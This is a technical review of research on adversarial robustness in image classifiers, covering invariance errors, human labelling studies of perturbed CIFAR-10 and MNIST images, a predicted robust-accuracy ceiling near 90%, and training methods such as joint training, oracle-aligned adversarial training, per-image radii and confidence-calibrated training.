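Robust accuracy counted MNIST models as correct when they kept the old label for an image that now showed a new digit, but on these photographs it counts a model as wrong when it correctly labels the new object. The 284 images make up about 11% of the model's 2,629 robust errors. Another 17% are the ambiguous images, which have no right answer, and the remaining 72% are ordinary sensitivity errors.

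Any invariance errors would be among the other 7,371 test photographs, which AutoAttack also altered without changing the model's answer. If people saw a new class in one of the altered versions, the model would have missed it. Bartoldson and colleagues didn't show these images to anyone and assumed that people would give all of them the original label. The study therefore doesn't show whether this model makes invariance errors within 8/255.

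The deceptive images could still reveal invariance errors in other models. Another robust model makes this error if it labels the unaltered photograph correctly and gives the same label to the deceptive version. Running several models on the 284 images would give a count of these errors without new human labels.

If 2.8% of test photographs have a label-changing neighbour within 8/255, a model with robust accuracy above 97.2% must make some invariance errors, because it keeps its answer on at least some of those neighbours. Today's models are far below that level. The best figure Bunzel lists for 2026 is 75.28%, less than two points above the 2024 record, and a model could in principle reach 75.28% without any invariance errors. The certified MNIST model at 0.4 could not have reached its score without them.

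### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the human study to explain a prediction. They had trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying number and quality, and fitted formulas to the resulting loss under attack. In one of these scaling laws, the loss with perfect synthetic images is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink to zero, but E remains. The fitted value of E was 0.48. The team converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their networks, which gives

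$$1.2575-0.7496\times 0.48\approx 0.898$$

or a ceiling of about 90%. Even approaching it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the team puts at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time.

Human accuracy was almost the same, at 90.46%. The average person labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, and the team assumed people would get the other 7,371 images right. Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as a sign that invalid images cause the ceiling.

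The match between the predicted ceiling and human accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. A second formula, fitted to more of the training runs, has an E of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of about 87%. Both predictions also extrapolate far beyond the networks the team trained. Part of the 10% human error comes from photographs that people misclassify even without an attack.

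Human accuracy also need not limit a model's score. The benchmark counts the original label as correct, so a sufficiently invariant model could beat people by ignoring changes that they see, as the certified MNIST model did at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the distances Yang and colleagues measured are easily large enough for a classifier to be constant on the ball around every training image. If current networks do level off near 90%, it is more likely because they tend to change their answer where people do, which would be a good sign that they are not too invariant.

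Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Models are then no longer marked down for correctly switching class. But they aren't marked down for ignoring a change of class either, so the revised score still can't reveal invariance errors. Keeping the deceptive images and scoring them against their new label would credit correct switches and also reveal invariance errors.

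The problem may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show one example in which the weaker attack used during training turns an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the image is still labeled a horse. They don't estimate how often this happens.

### Larger photographs

Bartoldson and colleagues left other benchmarks to future work, and there is no comparable estimate for ImageNet at 4/255. The strongest evidence that small changes can alter what people see in larger photographs comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). The team used ordinary and adversarially trained networks to find small changes to photographs, then asked people to name the category. Changes found with ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers, but changes of the same size found with adversarially trained networks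 disrupted them strongly, almost as much as they disrupted those networks themselves. The team could also steer people towards a category chosen in advance.

This supports the explanation for the CIFAR-10 results, since a robust network again found changes that an ordinary one missed. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, extra viewing time may not help people recover the right category, whereas earlier attacks made with ordinary networks had fooled people only under time pressure. The "wormholes" experiment measured the size of changes by L2 length, in a range where researchers had presumed human vision to be stable, so it doesn't show how often labels change within an L-infinity radius of 4/255. As on CIFAR-10, the robust networks responded to the same changes that people did, so these are not invariance errors either.

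*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) compared robust ImageNet models with people more directly, although it did not restrict the images to a norm ball. The researchers tested four models trained at 4/255, with AutoAttack accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3%. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one model confidently assigned to one class and another model to a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". They kept 1,008 pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, collecting ten answers for each picture.

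Participants agreed with one another fairly well, and the majority answer of the others predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. On images made to test one model against another, each model predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

The four models had to average 50% by design, because whenever two models disagree between two classes, a person's answer must match exactly one of them. It is more informative that no model did much better than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not involved in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

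These models clearly draw some boundaries between classes where people don't. But the pictures have no unaltered original, so they can't count as invariance errors, and a comparison among robust models can't show whether robust training moved the boundaries closer to people's or further away. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues (2020), which used pictures that a robust model and an ordinary one classified differently. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10 classes, people tended to agree with the robust model. The altered MNIST digits gave the opposite result. Both results can hold because Golan and colleagues searched for disagreements between models anywhere in the space of images, while the altered digits came from a search for label changes close to a real digit.

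### How large a class is for a network

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study a network's confident classifications rather than altering photographs. They ask how large the set of inputs is that the network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. A very large set would mean that the network can give the same confident answer to images that have little in common.

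They sample the set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 3. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For the natural photographs of a class, it was about 10, or about 20 by a second measure based on distances between neighbouring images. On ImageNet, the network's d exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528. The paper calls this gap between the network and the photographs exponential misalignment, because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

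This is invariance in a broad sense, but it has little to do with invariance errors. Most of the sampled inputs look like noise to people, so the oracle would return ⊥ and the definition would exclude them. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets every input the network classifies as a cat against natural photographs of cats, while people also recognise cats in pictures with noise, smudges and odd colours. The images people would call a cat must therefore vary in far more than 20 directions. The sampling method also affects d. If a slight adjustment makes the network confidently classify noise as a cat, the samples stay nearly as varied as the noise they started from, so a high d partly measures how easily the network's output changes.

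Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with higher robust accuracy had a lower dimension, although even the most robust had a far higher dimension than natural photographs. By this measure, robust training makes networks less invariant, as Engstrom and colleagues found for internal features. Some of the trend may come from the fixed 90% confidence threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even on photographs they label correctly, so the threshold is much more selective for them than for ordinary networks, which are often more than 95% confident.

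## Attempts to train against both errors

Tests on altered digits show that robust training can make a network miss when a digit's label changes, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that resisting both kinds of error would require new methods. The most direct method is to train a network on altered digits with the labels people give them. Rauter and colleagues tried this on MNIST in 2023. They knew of no earlier method that reduced invariance errors while keeping a network robust to ordinary attacks. They wrote that Jacobsen and colleagues had proposed a training loss against invariance in 2018 but hadn't reported how well networks trained with it withstood such attacks.

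### Joint training on MNIST

Rauter and colleagues used the network design of Mądry and colleagues. They trained one network on ordinary digits and further trained another on PGD images at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. They then retrained both networks in several ways with their 500 algorithm-generated digits, using the ten labellers' most common answer as the human label.

Each network was tested on the 10,000 ordinary test digits, 100 PGD images at a radius of 0.3, and the 100 hand-made images from the 2020 study. The original label counts as correct for the PGD images, and the human label counts as correct for the hand-made images.

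| Training | Ordinary digits | PGD images | Hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with the algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
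| Ordinary, then PGD images and altered digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training lowered the score on the hand-made images by 22 points. The architecture was the same, so this agrees with the earlier finding that robust training itself makes a network miss changes to an image's correct label.

Training in sequence failed because the second stage contained no PGD images. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the adversarially trained network on the altered digits alone, its accuracy on PGD images fluctuated and fell from 88.9% to 52.1%. Its accuracy rose by nine points on the hand-made images and almost three on ordinary digits. These changes are roughly what one would expect if the network had become more like an ordinary one, so the nine-point gain may have little to do with learning where labels change. The ordinary network was not robust to begin with, and retraining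 it on the altered digits slightly lowered both of its other scores.

In joint training, every step used 1,000 fresh PGD images and all 500 altered digits, so the network could not improve on one kind by forgetting the other. The jointly trained network was more accurate than the better sequential network on PGD images (79.0% against 52.1%) and hand-made images (71.0% against 67.0%). It did not beat plain adversarial training on both kinds of image, because its accuracy on PGD images was ten points lower.

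Part of the jointly trained network's advantage on the hand-made images could therefore come from being less robust. One check is to compare it with a random choice between the first two networks in the table. Using the adversarially trained network 89% of the time and the ordinary one otherwise would also give 79% on PGD images, but only about 60% on the hand-made ones, 11 points below joint training. A stricter comparison would use a network adversarially trained only until it reached 79% on PGD images, but Rauter and colleagues don't report one.

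### Why the algorithm's labels did harm

Rauter and colleagues describe the algorithm's label as the label of the starting image. If an 8 has become a clear 3, using this label trains the network to keep classifying the image as an 8, which is the invariance the experiment was meant to remove. This is consistent with the low scores on the hand-made images.

Original labels that no longer fit the altered images don't fully explain why the network's accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Many of the algorithm's images still look like the original digit, so their original label is correct. Adversarial training also keeps the original label on every altered image, and it doesn't destroy accuracy. The network may have overfitted badly to the 500 images, or the labels may have been wrong in some other way. The human labels were clearly the better choice,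 but the collapse probably exaggerates their advantage.

### The combined score

To choose between the networks, Rauter and colleagues assume that a share ψ of all attacks are label-changing images and the rest are PGD images. If I is a network's accuracy on the hand-made images and S its accuracy on the PGD images, the combined score is

$$C(\psi)=\psi I+(1-\psi)S$$

At ψ = 0.5, the score is 40.0% for the ordinary network, 73.4% for the adversarially trained one and 75.0% for the jointly trained one. Joint training overtakes adversarial training where their scores are equal:

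$$88.9(1-\psi)+57.9\psi=79.0(1-\psi)+71.0\psi$$

Collecting terms gives 9.9(1 − ψ) = 13.1ψ, so ψ = 9.9/23.0 ≈ 0.430. The ordinary network overtakes joint training where

$$79.0(1-\psi)+71.0\psi=80.0\psi$$

which gives ψ = 79.0/88.0 ≈ 0.898. Between these two points joint training has the highest score. Its lead is largest at ψ = 0.80, where it is 8.5 points ahead of both alternatives.

These crossing points are less precise than they look. With 100 test images, the 95% interval for a score of 71% runs from about 61% to 79%, which overlaps the interval for the adversarially trained network's 58%. Some published scores, such as 57.9%, can't come from scoring 100 images once, and the paper doesn't explain them.

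Training was also unstable. After 923 steps, the jointly trained network reached 87% on PGD images and 76% on the hand-made ones, much better than at the end of training. With those scores, joint training would win from ψ = 0.10 to ψ = 0.96. But Rauter and colleagues picked this step after seeing the results, so the scores are probably too high. A fair estimate would require choosing the stopping point on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another.

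About 43 of the 100 hand-made images probably never changed label, so the gain of 13 images over adversarial training could also come from classifying those images more accurately. But the algorithm made the training images and a person made the test images, so the network can't have succeeded just by memorising the algorithm's style. Rauter and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small network on one dataset with few altered images, and they recommend that future work on defences also report accuracy on label-changing images.

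### Adversarial training at 16/255

Having people label every attack made during training would be far too slow for photographs, so Addepalli and colleagues looked for an automatic way to tell label-changing attacks from label-preserving ones. They worked mainly on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 16/255, where both kinds occur.

Raising the radius of PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 81.1% to 64.9%. Addepalli and colleagues illustrate the cause with an image of a frog that an attack has made look partly like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training still labels the image a frog, so the network learns to ignore features it needs to recognise real deer.

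Even at 16/255, the balls around training photographs of different classes don't overlap, so the photographs' labels don't conflict. The drop in accuracy comes from how networks learn and generalise, and part of it may come simply from the difficulty of resisting larger harmless changes.

Addepalli and colleagues set three goals for a model at this radius. It should keep its prediction when the perturbation wouldn't change the label people give, adopt the new label when it would, and be free to give any answer when people can't label the image. Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, treats the first two cases separately.

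The method penalises changes that look large, so that its attacks preserve the label. Each attack maximises the classification loss minus λ times LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the activations two images produce inside a neural network. LPIPS didn't separate label-preserving attacks from label-changing ones when computed with a standard network, but it did with an adversarially trained one, so the method uses an averaged copy of the network being trained. The network then learns to give the attacked image the same class probabilities as the original.

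For label-changing attacks, the method relies on the fact that large attacks on a robust network often look like the class the network now predicts. It finds such an attack $\hat\delta$ at a radius of at least 16/255, shrinks it to the current training radius to get $\tilde\delta$, and minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(f(x+\tilde\delta)\ \Big\|\ \alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta)\Big)$$

Here f returns a probability for each class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The target mixes the network's prediction for the original photograph with its prediction for the strongly attacked one. In both cases, the total loss also includes the usual classification loss on the original photograph.

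The method increases the radius during training. It uses ordinary adversarial training up to 12/255 and alternates between the two kinds of attack at larger radii. During this last stage, λ rises from 0 to 1 and α falls from 1 to 0.8.

### How much the separation contributes

Addepalli and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table compares some of these versions with PGD training. GAMA is a strong attack that uses the network's gradients. Square is an attack that searches at random, and Addepalli and colleagues judge that it leaves the human label unchanged.

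| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Unaltered | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| Method without separation, fixed radius | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
| Method without separation, rising radius | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |

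The full method is 15.3 points more accurate on unaltered photographs than PGD training at the same radius. Separating the two kinds of attack accounts for only the last 3.1 of those points, and the rising radius accounts for 5.5. Separation also slightly improves accuracy under attack at 8/255 but lowers it at 16/255.

The lower score under GAMA at 16/255 might be a good sign, because a model loses points there when it correctly adopts a new label. But the score under Square, which is supposed to preserve the label, fell too, by just under a point. Without human labels for the attacked photographs, nobody can tell how many of the extra changed predictions were correct.

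With a larger network, the full method reached 58.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, against 56.2% for the strongest earlier method in the comparison. The two were equally accurate on unaltered photographs. The full method's advantage was greater on high-contrast photographs, where a change of a given size is less likely to alter what people see. Addepalli and colleagues take this as evidence that the method resists the right attacks. The evidence is indirect at best, because the tests measure only how often the model keeps the original label.

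They didn't measure invariance errors. They considered human labelling impractical, so they tested substitutes for the three goals: accuracy on unaltered photographs, robustness at 8/255, and robustness at 16/255 to attacks presumed not to change what the photograph shows. None of these scores penalises a model for keeping the old label on a photograph that now shows something else.

### The network as a stand-in for people

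A more basic problem with the method is that it uses the predictions of the network being trained to determine which attacks change the label. If people see a deer but the network still classifies the image as a frog, the training target is "frog". The method therefore gives no correction when the network makes an invariance error.

Even when the network does notice the change, the target rarely tells it to switch. Suppose it gives the original photograph a probability of 0.90 for frog and 0.05 for deer, and the strongly attacked version 0.20 for frog and 0.70 for deer. With α = 0.8, the target is

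$$0.8\times0.90+0.2\times0.20=0.76$$

for frog and 0.18 for deer. The new class can come out on top only if its original probability was less than 0.25 below the old one's. For most photographs, then, the method makes the network less certain of the old label without teaching it a new one.

The perceptual distance has the same weakness. In a supplement, Addepalli and colleagues argue that a large enough λ guarantees a label-preserving attack, because an image with a new label must have clearly different values inside a robust network. The classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white is a counterexample, since it can give two digits with different labels identical values throughout. (A very large λ still makes the attack harmless, but only by shrinking the change to almost nothing.)

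On photographs the stand-in is less bad than it would be on MNIST, since people sometimes agreed with a robust network's new label even at a perturbation size of 8/255. But they still saw the original class in most of the images the network got wrong. The share of changes that convince people is presumably higher at 16/255, but nobody has measured it for the attacks used in this training.

### A separate radius for each image

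Other methods keep the same labels but change the radius within which the network's prediction must stay the same. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes larger and adaptive radii as ways to shift the balance between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness. Choosing a radius for each image could also prevent invariance errors, as long as the radius is smaller than the smallest change that alters the image's true class.

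*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives each training image its own radius, which should be as large as possible without reaching another class. The paper gives the example of a bird photograph whose ball of radius 8/255 contains images of deer. Because the distance to another class is unknown, the method adjusts each radius according to how well the network withstands attacks during training. In each pass through the data, PGD attacks the image at a slightly larger radius than before. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the radius grows. If it fails at the larger radius but withstands an attack at the old one, the radius stays the same. Otherwise, the radius shrinks.

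Giving each training photograph its own radius raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered its accuracy under a long PGD attack from 42.4% to 41.2%. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 51.0% to 62.7%, but accuracy under attack at 16/255 fell from 35.8% to 22.7%. Judging by eye, Balaji and colleagues found that the photographs given small radii often looked ambiguous and that many turned into a visibly different class at 16/255. They measured accuracy on unaltered images, under two kinds of attack and under common corruptions such as blur, but did not measure invariance errors.

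The rule could even make such errors worse, because it shrinks the radius when a network is too sensitive but enlarges it when a network is too invariant. If people see a digit change class at a radius of 0.3 but the network's prediction stays the same, PGD finds no error and the radius grows past 0.3. The network then trains on a still larger ball with the old label.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) sets the size of each attack by the network's own margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the network's answer becomes wrong. The method estimates the smallest successful attack on each correctly classified image and trains on the attacked image with the original label. This pushes the boundary outwards, and the method stops pushing once the margin reaches a chosen cap.

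On CIFAR-10, MMA training with a cap of 32/255 kept 84.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs, while PGD training at a fixed 24/255 fell to about 11%. The cap did no harm because the network couldn't reach it for most photographs. However, *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA training is no more robust than standard adversarial training against AutoAttack.

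On MNIST the network can reach the cap, so the individual radii offer little protection against invariance errors. With a cap of 0.45, one MMA network kept the original label for 85% of test digits under attack at radius 0.4, but people saw a new digit in 88% of the hand-made images at that radius. If both rates hold for the whole test set, at least 73% of digits passed the robustness test despite having a label-changing neighbour. Some of these may not be invariance errors, since no certificate guarantees that the network's label stays the same throughout the ball. Ding and colleagues report only accuracy on unaltered images and under attack, and the network succeeds by those measures.

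### Less margin where it is excessive

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary too far from examples in certain attack directions. Their helper-based adversarial training adds deliberately mislabelled examples to reduce the excess margin. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly reports that as the training radius grows, more examples end up with too large a margin, especially those near the boundary.

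Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that removing excessive margin raises accuracy without a loss of robustness. It could also reduce invariance errors, because an excessive margin seems much like over-robustness. But neither the accuracy score nor the robustness score measures invariance errors, so their result doesn't establish whether the boundary moved closer to the point where people start to label the image differently.

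In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the photographs that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Weakening or removing the attacks on these photographs during training hardly affected the network's final robustness, and weakening them by a suitable amount improved its accuracy on unaltered photographs. Weakening or removing the attacks on the other photographs greatly reduced robustness.

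Wang and colleagues then want a network's internal values to change in proportion to the change in the image, as long as its final label stays the same. Halfway through an attack, the values in every layer should have moved half as far as they do by the end. They work toward this with smaller attacks near the boundary and a loss that compares predictions for blends of attacked images. They report a better balance of accuracy and robustness than 14 related methods.

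This could make changes of class easier to detect inside a network, but it doesn't require the network's output label to change with the class. Wang and colleagues still want the same final label throughout the ball, so a network that met their goal perfectly would make an invariance error on any image in the ball that belonged to another class.

### Confidence that falls with distance

Instead of choosing where the label should change, a network can become less certain as an image moves away from the original. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train on unaltered images with their usual labels and on attacked images with softened ones. For an attack δ and K classes, the original class has a target probability of

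$$\lambda(\delta)+\frac{1-\lambda(\delta)}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

and the remaining probability is split equally among the other classes. They set ρ to 10, which makes confidence fall very quickly. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the target for the original digit is 41% after a change of 0.03 and barely above 10% after a change of 0.15. At 0.3 all ten digits are equally likely. The classifier then refuses to answer when its highest probability is too low, with the threshold set so that it still accepts 99% of the unaltered digits it gets right.

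When two inputs with different labels lie in each other's balls, ordinary adversarial training misclassifies the rarer one. Stutz and colleagues prove that, in this simple case, the best classifier under their loss gets both right, because the softened label at distance ε no longer gives the wrong class more probability.

On MNIST, the network trained with this method had an error under attack of 7.4% at radius 0.3 and 11.9% at 0.4, counting only predictions above a confidence threshold. The corresponding errors for standard adversarial training were 1.7% and 100%. On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the error on unaltered photographs from 16.6% to 10.1% but was slightly less robust at the training radius of 0.03.

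Refusing to answer would make many invariance errors less serious. If a 3 has become a clear 5, "no answer" is still not correct, but it's better than a confident 3. Stutz and colleagues show that their network's confidence drops as a 2 blends into a 7, while an adversarially trained network stays confident throughout. This is encouraging because the algorithm for L-infinity changes also blends digits. However, training softens the labels only of images that the attack finds, and the attack searches for images that the network confidently assigns to a class other than the original label. The attack could therefore miss an altered digit on which the network confidently keeps the old label.

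The main experiments don't measure invariance errors, and their error rate counts a confident prediction of the original label as correct even at a perturbation size of 0.4. Running the network on the released altered digits would show how often it rejects the image, predicts the new digit or confidently predicts the old one. This would require no new human labels.
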